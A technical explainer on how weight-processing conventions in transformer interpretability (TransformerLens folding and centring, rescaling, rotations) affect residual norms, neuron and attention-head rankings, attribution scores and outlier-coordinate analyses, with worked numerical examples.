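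TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends centred weights for studying residual norms, saying that they give the residual stream "a meaningful zero". This is a sound reason for LayerNorm models, since LayerNorm subtracts the mean before each layer uses the residual stream. For example, the vector (4, 2, 0) has a squared length of 20, of which the mean contributes 12. Centring it gives (2, 0, −2), which has a length of √8 ≈ 2.83. But an analyst with raw weights can get the same length by subtracting the mean from the recorded activations.

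*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAE training library SAELens, says it is often best to do the opposite and switch off the centring of written weights. The choice also matters when using the trained SAE. An encoder direction of (1, 0, 0) gives 4 on the raw vector above and 2 on the centred one, so a feature with a threshold of 3 would be active only on the raw vector. An SAE should therefore run on a model loaded the same way as the one used to generate its training data.

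### Value biases and head matrices

Each head's value bias adds a constant vector to the head's output. TransformerLens moves these constants into the attention layer's output bias:

new b_O = b_O + Σ_h b_V^h W_O^h

Here h runs over the heads in the layer. Each b_V then becomes zero. The layer's total output stays the same, but how it is divided among the heads changes. Suppose a head writes (3, 1) at some position, of which (2, 0) comes from its value bias. After the move, the head writes (1, 1), and the length of its output drops from 3.16 to 1.41.

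This also changes the effect of deleting a head by setting its output to zero. In the raw model, the deletion removes the constant (2, 0) along with the rest of the head's output, but in the processed model the constant stays in the output bias. The two deletions can therefore have different effects on the model's predictions.

The optional fifth step deals with the freedom to insert an invertible matrix between W_V and W_O or between W_Q and W_K. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as U S V^T, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is diagonal. TransformerLens decomposes W_V W_O this way, then sets W_V to US and W_O to V^T. The new W_O preserves length, so the vector the head writes is exactly as long as the weighted sum of values inside the head. For queries and keys, TransformerLens splits S evenly, setting W_Q to U√S and W_K to V√S.

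These rules extend two of the conventions for a single neuron from scalars to matrices. The value-output rule corresponds to setting the output weight to 1, and the query-key rule to making both weights equal. If the singular values all differ, the only remaining choice is a sign for each pair of singular vectors. The step is off by default because it is slow and has few uses. Its query-key half is unsuitable for models with RoPE, because the matrices it inserts would generally mix planes that rotate at different speeds.

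### The change of default in TransformerLens 3.0

The library's original loader, HookedTransformer, processed every model unless the user turned processing off. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lists folding, both kinds of centring and the value-bias step as on by default, and refactoring as off.

The default changed on 17 April 2026, when Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which keeps the raw Hugging Face weights. The new loader wraps the original model code, so volunteers no longer have to reimplement each architecture inside the library and risk introducing bugs. Users who want the old processing have to switch on compatibility mode after loading. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as "the biggest behavioral change" of the release.

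Both conventions are now in use. HookedTransformer still works in all 3.x versions and processes weights by default, though the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major release. Two people using the same library version and the same model can therefore record residual lengths of 4.47 and 2.83 for the same token, depending on which loader they call. Compatibility mode can also supply the old activation names without changing the weights, so reporting that it was on doesn't establish whether the weights were processed. Reproducing a result requires knowing the loader, the library version and the individual settings. When compatibility mode does process the weights, it overwrites them, and the model must be loaded again to recover the raw ones.

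For a LayerNorm model, the raw and default processed versions compare as follows:

| Measurement | Same in both? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities, loss, most likely token | Yes | Every step preserves them |
| Difference between two logits at one position | Yes | The shift cancels |
| A single logit | No | Centred unembedding |
| Queries, keys and attention weights | Yes | Folding preserves what each matrix computes |
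| MLP neuron activations | Yes | Folding preserves what each matrix computes |
| Values and the outputs of single heads | No | Moved value biases and centring |
| Residual vectors: entries, lengths, cosines | No | Centring |
| Standard deviation of a residual vector's entries | Yes | The mean does not affect it |
| Output of a normalization layer | No | Folded gain and bias |
| Reading weights: entries, lengths, cosines | No | Folded gain and centring |
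| Writing weights: entries, lengths, cosines | No | Centring |

Correct processing of an RMSNorm model does not centre the reading or writing weights. The residual vectors and writing weights therefore stay identical to the raw ones, but folding still changes the reading weights. Processing is more likely to change scores computed from weights alone, such as the size of a head's matrices, than it is to change activations, because nearly every step changes some matrix.

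In compatibility mode, the logits don't match Hugging Face's because the unembedding is centred. The guide to the mode attributes the mismatch to folding, but folding preserves the logits up to rounding. An analyst who needs the original logits can switch off centring of the unembedding and keep the other steps.

Rounding limits how closely two versions can agree. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the new loader and Hugging Face's code typically differ by less than 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic, and a difference of 0.0001 or more suggests a bug. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, differences of up to 0.01 are ordinary. Repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic settles doubtful cases, because it shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude without shrinking a real error. If the discrepancy appears only after processing, switching the steps on one at a time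 shows which one caused it.

Mixture-of-experts models are the most sensitive to rounding, because a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a typical error of about 0.002 in the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in half precision, and recommends higher precision or raw weights. The old loader includes similar advice for any model in reduced precision, so the convention that is easiest to interpret may not be the most numerically accurate.

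### The size of the residual stream

None of these steps fixes the overall scale of the residual stream. An analyst can still multiply everything written to it by a constant c, and the outputs stay the same except for the effect of ε, the small constant in the normalization layers' denominator. With a typical ε of 0.00001 and a vector whose standard deviation is 1, ε changes the normalized output by about 0.0005 per cent. If the analyst shrinks the stream a hundredfold without adjusting ε, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the normalized output is 4.7 per cent too small. Multiplying ε by c² makes the outputs match exactly.

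A residual norm of 300 is therefore uninformative by itself, and so is a tenfold difference in norms between two models. The ratio of norms between two layers of the same model is more informative, because c cancels. In a LayerNorm model, the analyst should centre the vectors before taking this ratio. Otherwise the ratio is not invariant, because an equivalent version of the model could have any mean at either layer. Suppose the residual vector is (4, 2, 0) at one layer and (5, 1, −3) at a later one. Its raw length grows by a factor of 1.32, but its centred length doubles, from 2.83 to 5.66.

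In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norms of the residual vectors with centred weights grow by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. This average excludes the first token in the text, which behaves differently. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) also found roughly exponential growth across the models it examined. Rescaling the stream would change every norm but not the growth rate.

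Some growth is to be expected from adding vectors together. The squared length after an update f to a residual vector r is:

‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r·f + ‖f‖²

An update lengthens the existing vector r unless it points against r, and the amount of growth depends on the angle between them. To lengthen r by 4.5 per cent, a perpendicular update has to be 30 per cent as long as r, but an update in the same direction needs to be only 4.5 per cent as long. The layers' outputs in GPT-2 XL fall between these extremes, since r grows more than it would if they were perpendicular to it and less than if they were fully aligned with it.

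The stream's exponential growth needs further explanation, because each layer reads a normalized vector, from which the stream's size has been removed. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can therefore match its output to that size only on average, writing too much for some tokens and too little for others. If all layers wrote perpendicular vectors of equal length, the stream would grow as the square root of depth, by about 9.5 per cent at layer 5 but only 1.2 per cent at layer 40. Steady growth of 4.5 per cent per layer requires later layers to write larger vectors.

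In GPT-2 XL, the products W_V W_O get larger with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. That measurement used folded weights, so some or all of the increase may come from the gains of the normalization layers. The choice of convention changes which parameters hold the growth, but it doesn't change the growth in the layers' outputs. One hypothesis, still a guess, is that the outputs grow because normalization makes old information hard to erase precisely, so the network adds larger new vectors to outweigh it.

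Newer designs often limit the growth deliberately. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several, including one that multiplies the output of each normalization layer by 1/√(ℓ + 1), where ℓ is the layer number. This factor works like a gain, so an analyst who folds the gains has to fold it too. Otherwise, the reading weights at layer 15, for example, will be four times too large, because the factor there is 1/4.

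The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a transformer that divides the stream by the square root of the number of attention and MLP layers that have written to it so far. If those layers write perpendicular vectors of equal size, the stream stays the same size at every depth. Because each layer normalizes what it reads, a transformer with the same weights but no division would compute the same function, apart from ε. Its stream would be ten times larger after 100 layers that write such vectors.

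Growth ratios are thus fixed only in architectures where the skip connection carries the stream forward unscaled, as in GPT-2. To compare GPT-2 with a model like Beam, an analyst can instead divide the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream it joins, measuring both when they are added. Rescaling the stream leaves this ratio unchanged because it multiplies both lengths by the same factor, even if that factor differs from layer to layer.

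## Ranking neurons, heads and inputs by size

Analysts often begin by ranking neurons by how strongly they fire, attention heads by how strongly they are linked, or input words by how much they mattered. Many of the scales in a transformer belong to individual parts, and two equivalent versions of the network can differ in just one of them, which can change the ranking. A single scale shared by the whole network would not affect the order.

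### Neurons

Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons. Neuron A's input weights have norm 1 and its output weights have norm 4. For neuron B, the norms are 2 and 1, so B ranks first by input norm. Multiplying A's input weights by 3 and dividing its output weights by 3 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but A now ranks first, by 3 to 2. The product of the input and output norms is 4 for A and 2 for B both before and after this change.

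The table also includes scores that depend on the input. It assumes that both neurons read the same direction and write the same direction, that the input has length 1 along the read direction, and that the analyst wants to explain the output along the write direction.

| Score | A | A rescaled by 3 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input norm | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Output norm | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Activation | 1 | 3 | 2 |
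| Gradient with respect to the activation | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Product of norms | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Rescaling leaves gradient times activation unchanged because it multiplies the activation by a factor c and divides the gradient by c. Let a be the original activation and y the quantity to explain. The rescaled activation is ca, and the weights applied to it are divided by c. A small increase in the new activation therefore moves y by 1/c as much as before, so the gradient is (1/c) · ∂y/∂a. Multiplying this by ca gives a · ∂y/∂a again.

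*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) derives the same rule for weights. When rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it divides the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight by c, so gradient times weight is also invariant. In the one-neuron network with input 2 and weights 3 and 5, the output is 30, its gradients with respect to the weights are 10 and 6, and both products are 30. Rescaling the weights to 30 and 0.5 changes the gradients to 1 and 60, but both products are still 30.

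*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that if moving the weights along some direction never changes the loss, the gradient has no component in that direction. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its output weights by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The sum of gradient times weight over the input weights and bias must therefore equal the sum over the output weights, so an analyst can use either as the neuron's score.

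Rescaling a neuron leaves the product of its norms unchanged for ReLU, but not for every activation function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) covers activation functions with σ(cz) = c^p σ(z) for positive c. For these, multiplying the input weights by c requires dividing the output weights by c^p. ReLU has p = 1, but squared ReLU has p = 2, so its invariant is the squared input norm times the output norm. With the same starting weights, this invariant is 4 for both neurons, so they tie. The plain product ranks A first by 4 to 2, but after rescaling A by 3 it ranks B first by 2 to 1.33. Gradient times activation needs no correction for p.

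Rankings by activation have this ambiguity in gated MLPs but not in GELU layers, which have no free scale. Even in a GELU layer, a neuron with a large activation can contribute little if its output weights are small.

The product of a neuron's input and output norms doesn't depend on the neuron's own scale, but it does depend on whether the gains of the preceding normalization layer are folded into the weights. Suppose A's input weights are (1, 0) and B's are (0, 2), and the gains on the two inputs are 1 and 4. Folding in the gains leaves A's input norm at 1 but raises B's from 2 to 8. A's product stays at 4 while B's rises from 2 to 8, so B now ranks above A. The folded weights are again the better choice, and gradient times activation is the same in both versions.

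An invariant score can still be a poor measure of importance. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but deleting a neuron is a large change. A ReLU neuron that is off for a given input gets a score of zero even if a slightly different input would switch it on.

### Flat minima

Dinh and colleagues were studying generalization rather than neuron rankings. They used rescaling to challenge the popular explanation that trained networks perform well on new data because training tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, whose largest eigenvalue gives the greatest curvature in any direction.

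A network with one neuron, input 1 and target 15 shows the difficulty. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 15)², so any positive weights whose product is 15 fit perfectly. At these solutions, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂², which is 34 for weights 3 and 5, about 900 for weights 30 and 0.5, and 30 when the weights are equal. All three networks compute the same function, so they generalize equally well. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian isn't zero.

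An older definition of a minimum's flatness is the volume of the connected region around it where the loss stays low. Rescaling the weights extends this region indefinitely, so the volume is infinite at every minimum. The measure is therefore invariant to rescaling, but it can't be used to compare minima.

Later measures correct for the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared norm of the weights. In the example, the curvature along w₁ is w₂², so the corrected value is w₁²w₂² = 225 in every version. Adaptive sharpness similarly tests changes in proportion to each weight.

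These corrections worked fairly well for older image networks but poorly for transformers. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attribute the failure to attention, where a matching change to the keys can cancel an invertible matrix applied to the queries. Correcting each weight separately can't undo this mixing. The paper defines a sharpness measure that accounts for all such changes and finds that it correlates strongly with generalization in large image and language transformers. Researchers still debate flatness itself, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly.

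Two equivalent networks can also behave differently if training resumes. In experiments from *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling a network partway through training made its measured sharpness spike. The larger gradients disrupted the next few updates, and the function changed before returning to nearly what it had been. A model's scales therefore matter to an analyst who plans to fine-tune it, even though they don't affect its current outputs.

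### Links between attention heads

Analysts would like to find which later heads read what an earlier head writes, using the weights alone and without choosing example texts. Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score for this purpose. Write W_OV = W_V W_O for the earlier head and W'_QK = W'_Q W'_K^T for the later one. The score for the link from the earlier head's output to the later head's query is:

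CS = ‖W_OV W'_QK‖ / (‖W_OV‖ · ‖W'_QK‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for the link to the later head's key uses the transpose of W'_QK, and the score for the link to its value uses W'_OV instead. The score lies between 0 and 1. It uses only products that the invertible changes inside a head do not affect, and dividing by the norms removes each head's overall scale.

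The score still gives more weight to some directions than to others. Let u_j be the perpendicular unit directions the earlier head writes, with strengths σ_j, and r_i the directions the later head reads, with strengths s_i. These are singular vectors and singular values of the two matrices. Then:

CS² = Σ_ij s_i² σ_j² (r_i · u_j)² / (Σ_i s_i² · Σ_j σ_j²)

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate this sum. Their alternative, the projection kernel, drops the strengths:

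PK = Σ_ij (r_i · u_j)² = Σ_i cos² θ_i

The angles θ_i are the principal angles between the space the earlier head can write to and the space the later head can read from. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each space, and each further angle comes from the closest pair perpendicular to those already chosen. The kernel ranges from 0 to the width of a head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. Two random 64-dimensional spaces in the model's 768-dimensional stream would score about 5.3.

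Suppose an earlier head writes one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 1. One later head reads the strong direction, a second reads the weak one, and each also reads an unrelated direction just as strongly. The composition scores are 0.70 and 0.07, but the projection kernel is 1 for both, because each later head shares one dimension with the earlier head. The kernel measures only how much the spaces overlap, while the composition score also reflects how strongly the heads use the overlap. But the composition score weights directions as if inputs were spread evenly across them. Real activations aren't, so a direction with a large singular value may carry little signal in practice.

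#### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both scores for all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers in GPT-2 small. The two rankings agreed well over all pairs, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 for links to queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either score, the correlations fell to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19.

Part of that fall comes from keeping only pairs that score highly on at least one measure. This removes pairs that are low on both, which lowers the correlation even between measures that broadly agree. Still, analysts mostly look at the top of such a ranking, where the choice of score matters a great deal.

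The researchers checked the rankings against known circuits to see which was more useful. A small two-layer model contains previous-token heads, which copy information about the preceding token, and induction heads, which use that information to continue a repeated sequence. The projection kernel was large for the links from two previous-token heads to the keys of the top induction head, and small for every other pair of heads in that comparison. The composition score was large for only one of the two links, and noisier for the other pairs.

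For GPT-2 small they used the circuit that Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues described in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In this circuit, S-inhibition heads steer name-mover heads away from the repeated name by acting on their queries. The projection kernel's 20 highest output-to-query scores included links from S-inhibition head L8H10 (layer 8, head 10) to the name mover L9H6 and to two backup name movers. The kernel also recovered links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. The composition score recovered fewer of these previous-token links, and many of its top links involved unlabelled heads in early layers, which made the name-mover links less visible.

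The kernel also missed some links. Duplicate-token and induction heads are known to feed the keys of S-inhibition heads, but none of these pairs scored in the top 30. Only one of its top 20 output-to-value links connected two labelled heads.

A broader test measured how well each ranking picked out the 36 labelled heads from the model's 144. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random ranking would give about 0.25:

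| Link | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Output to key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Output to value | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The kernel also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). For output-to-value links in GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity scored higher than the kernel, with scores above 0.4. All these tests measure how well a score finds heads that researchers had already labelled for one task. A high composition score between unlabelled heads may reflect a real link in some other circuit.

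#### What folding and centring do to the rankings

Yamagiwa and colleagues then repeated the GPT-2 small analysis on folded and centred weights, which give the same predictions. They compared the top 20 links of each type before and after:

| Link | Projection kernel: links kept | Composition score: links kept |
|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Output to key | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
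| Output to value | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Total | 57 of 60 | 16 of 60 |

Changing the form of the weights replaced nearly three quarters of the strongest links by composition score with others. Over all pairs of heads, the correlation between the old and new composition scores fell as low as 0.55 for one combination of weights, while the kernel's correlations averaged 0.99. The composition score changed most for links involving queries or keys.

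TransformerLens removed its old loader, which folded and centred weights by default, in version 4.0.0 in September 2026. Code that computes composition scores from a model's default weights can now produce a mostly different list of top links between heads than it did a year earlier. This affects anyone trying to reproduce a published diagram of those links.

#### Whether the projection kernel depends on convention

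Changing the basis inside a head can't affect the projection kernel. Replacing W_O with S⁻¹W_O mixes its rows, but the mixed rows span the same space, and the same holds for the columns of W_Q. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested a simpler score that lacks this advantage because it puts W_O and W'_Q directly into the composition formula. Stretching one coordinate of the query and shrinking the matching coordinate of the key changes that score without changing what the head computes.

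Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the kernel either, because it turns all the spaces together and preserves the angles between them, but folding can change it. In the earlier folding example, gains of 2 and 1 turned the reading weights (1, 1) into (2, 1). If these are the query weights of a head of width 1, and an earlier head writes along (1, −1), the kernel rises from 0 to 0.1. The agreement on 57 of 60 links was found in GPT-2 small, so a model with more uneven gains could give a different result. One likely reason for the agreement is that the kernel spreads its total over many directions, so a few large gains change it less than they change the composition score.

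Written vectors and reading weights change in opposite ways when the residual stream is rescaled. In a model without normalization layers, an analyst can stretch the stream's second coordinate threefold and shrink the matching reading weights threefold without changing what the model computes. A head that wrote (1, 1) then writes (1, 3), while a later head's reading weights of (1, 0) stay the same. The dot product of the written vector and the reading weights, which is what the later head receives, stays at 1. But their squared cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the written vector is longer. Any angle between a write and a read therefore depends on the metric, the rule for measuring length in the residual stream.

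Normalization layers supply such a rule, since they divide by a particular length. Once the weights are folded (and centred, for LayerNorm), the only remaining changes to the stream are rotations and a change of overall size, so both scores have the same value in every equivalent version. These weights are also more meaningful to compare, because they include the gains that act between the two heads and leave out any overlap that LayerNorm would discard. The remaining choice is whether to count shared dimensions or weigh them by strength.

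### Inputs

Attribution methods rank the parts of an input, such as words or pixels, by how much each contributed to an output. Such a ranking should satisfy implementation invariance, an axiom Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017. The axiom requires two networks that compute the same function to give the same attributions. This is broader than invariance under changes of weights, because it also covers networks that compute the function in different steps.

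Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) violates it. LRP passes the output score back through the network, splitting it at each step among the values that produced it. In a linear layer, each value gets a share in proportion to its contribution. The scale of a ReLU neuron cancels from these proportions, so rescaling the neuron doesn't affect LRP's results, except through a small constant that prevents division by zero.

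Regrouping a calculation can change the scores this method gives. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a version for transformers that splits relevance equally between two values when the network multiplies them. Suppose the function is x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, AttnLRP gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which it then splits into 6 and 6, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6). The highest-scoring input changes from x₃ to x₁, though the function is the same.

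Leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes, gives every input a score of 24 in both networks. Gradient times input gives the same scores. With either method, the scores sum to 72, three times the output. LRP's scores sum to exactly the output, but how it divides the output among the inputs depends on the grouping.

You et al. tested this on attention without a softmax, where a network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first. They built one network of each kind with the same weights and ran both on small images of handwritten digits. AttnLRP's attributions in the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one, both gave a correlation of 1. The softmax in ordinary attention blocks this particular regrouping, so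 the result doesn't show how large the effect is in a standard language model.

Integrated gradients passed the test but was still inaccurate. Its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP. On BERT, a standard transformer with a softmax, LRP's agreement with leave-one-out depended more on how it treated attention weights. Treating them as constants raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 on short film reviews, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on long ones.

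One remedy is to adopt a convention before running LRP. For image networks, researchers merge certain normalization layers into the neighbouring weights so that equivalent models have the same form. You et al. suggest similarly treating larger blocks of attention as single units, but they didn't test this.

#### The choice of zero

Attributions can also depend on where the input scale starts. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, changing only the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The first layer computes w·x + b in the original and w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) in the copy, where m is the shift, so every later activation is the same.

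The gradients matched in the two networks, but gradient times input did not. For a single weight of 3, an input of 2 and no bias, the output and the score are both 6. Subtracting 1 from the input and adding a bias of 3 leaves the output at 6, but the score drops to 3. LRP failed for the same reason. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was an image of zeros, which is black in one encoding and white in the other, but not when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted with the pixels.

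A baseline that adjusts to one kind of shift may not adjust to another. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the attributions even with the darkest-value baseline. They also designed a shift that made gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat in the explanation of a digit. Leave-one-out attributions are also sensitive to such shifts if the method removes a pixel by setting it to zero. To reproduce an attribution in a shifted encoding, an analyst has to shift the baseline by the same vector as the data.

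The same problem arises inside a transformer. In the earlier example, moving the constant from a head's value bias into the layer's output bias changed what the head writes from (3, 1) to (1, 1). If the gradient of the model's output with respect to the residual stream is (1, 1), the move lowers the head's gradient-times-activation score from 4 to 2, so the head would then rank below one with a score of 3.

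Multiplying the gradient by the difference between a head's outputs on two inputs avoids this. The constant cancels in the difference, and any rescaling cancels when the difference is multiplied by the gradient. If the head writes (3, 1) on one input and (2, 3) on another, the difference is (1, −2) whether or not the constant has moved, and the score is −1 in both versions.

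## Reading single coordinates of the residual stream

The residual vector at each position is a list of d numbers, and an analyst can study one entry at a time. The analyst might find that dimension 1037 encodes whether the text is in French. This could be correct for one stored copy of a model even if no single dimension encodes it in an equivalent copy, where a change of basis has mixed dimension 1037 with the others.

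In a residual stream with two coordinates, a neuron with reading weights (2, 1) receives 10 from an activation of (5, 0). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the activation into (3.54, 3.54) and the reading weights into (0.71, 2.12). The neuron still receives 10, and the activation still has length 5, so RMSNorm divides by the same number. But the first coordinate no longer stands out, and an analyst who looks at one coordinate at a time won't notice the large component, which now lies along the diagonal.

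This rotation is permitted only after the gains are folded. When the gains are explicit and unequal, the permitted changes are signed permutations, which can turn (5, 0) into (0, 5) or (0, −5) but can't spread the 5 across both coordinates. The vector therefore still has one large coordinate, though its position and sign can change.

### Outlier coordinates in real models

Large language models do have coordinates like the 5 in this example. Tim Dettmers reported residual coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues found that the same coordinates are outliers regardless of the input, and that their values are most extreme at the first token.

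Outliers make it harder to compress models by storing numbers at low precision. Suppose one coordinate is 70, the other 4,095 are around 1 in size, and a 4-bit format stores each coordinate as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7. To reach 70, each step has to be 10, so all the other coordinates round to zero. A random rotation spreads the 70 over all 4,096 coordinates, and its contribution to each is typically about 70/√4,096 ≈ 1.1 in size. The largest coordinate is then around 5 or 6, so each step can be less than 1 and rounding preserves much more of the original vector.

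QuaRot, a compression method from 2024, removes outliers from real models this way. SliceGPT instead uses rotation to prepare a model for deleting whole rows and columns of its weight matrices. As Sweeney notes, both methods fold the gains first, which allows any rotation. The rotation itself doesn't reduce accuracy, so the model doesn't need its large component to lie on a single axis. An analyst who studies a model prepared with QuaRot will find no outlier coordinates, although the original had them and computes the same function up to rounding.

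### The kurtosis test

A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training singles out its axes. To detect this in activations without choosing a threshold for outliers, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d entries of one residual vector x with mean μ, it is:

Kurtosis = [Σ_i (x_i − μ)⁴ / d] / [Σ_i (x_i − μ)² / d]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 1,280 entries with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of about 1,278. The latter value grows with the vector's width, d, so kurtosis values from models of different widths are not directly comparable.

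If no axes are privileged, each feature should point in a random direction. The entries of a random direction in many dimensions behave like independent samples from a normal distribution, up to a common scale. A residual vector is a sum of such directions, and sums of normal variables are normal, so its entries should have a kurtosis of 3. An average kurtosis above 3 over many tokens is evidence of a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because features with normally distributed strengths would give the same result even if each had its own axis.

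Elhage and colleagues applied the test to a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens, and the kurtosis was far above 3. When they applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3. The test therefore measures how the activations line up with a chosen set of axes, so its results can differ between two equivalent versions of a network.

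### Why training favours the stored axes

The architecture gives little reason for outliers to line up with coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues tried to find the cause by elimination. One possible cause was LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and separate gains both depend on the choice of axes. They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and so doesn't depend on the axes. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

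Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses accuracy, so training might favor models that keep them in separate coordinates. Rotating a trained model, as described earlier, barely changed its loss, which was evidence against this explanation. To test whether precision mattered during training, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation at every point, and the other used a different rotation at each.

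Both models trained as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. After the rotation, in the coordinates that the layers' weights act on, the activations of the model with a shared rotation had tails about as heavy as the baseline's, while those of the model with separate rotations had only slightly heavy tails. The outliers therefore align with the axes in which the weights are stored, and they become large only when many layers share those axes.

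This left Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. If two weights have the gradient (4, 1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (2.12, 3.54). Adam again moves both coordinates equally, but in the original coordinates this step is (1.41, 0), a different direction from before. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves along (4, 1) in both cases, because its steps are proportional to the gradient.

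Elhage and colleagues concluded only tentatively that Adam was responsible, because they had not trained a model without it and couldn't rule out an unidentified cause.

### Tests with other optimizers

Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with SGD with momentum, which treats all directions alike, on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis of the residual stream activations rose to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution. With SGD, it stayed at about 3 throughout training. They considered this enough to settle whether Adam causes the high kurtosis. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison is practical only for a small model.

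Kaul and colleagues tested more combinations on GPT-2-style models with about 130 million parameters. They also designed an optimizer, OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient of each group of weights by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It works much like Adam, but it favours the rotated axes instead of the axes in which the weights are stored. Some of the models used a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head's attention weights sum to nearly 0 instead of always summing to 1.

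| Optimizer | Gains in RMSNorm | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | Modified | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Single | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |
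| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 381 | 26.7 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. RMSProp, like Adam, scales each weight's update separately.

The first six rows support the Adam explanation. With a single gain and the modified softmax, changing only the optimizer's preferred axes lowers the kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 and barely affects perplexity. The last two rows show that Adam's preference for the stored axes isn't the only cause. When each coordinate has its own gain, as in Llama and Qwen, outliers appear even with OrthoAdam. Outliers also appeared when Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains and kept Adam, so separate gains aren't necessary for outliers, though they may still be sufficient. Kaul and colleagues didn't train a model with SGD and separate gains, which would test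 this more directly.

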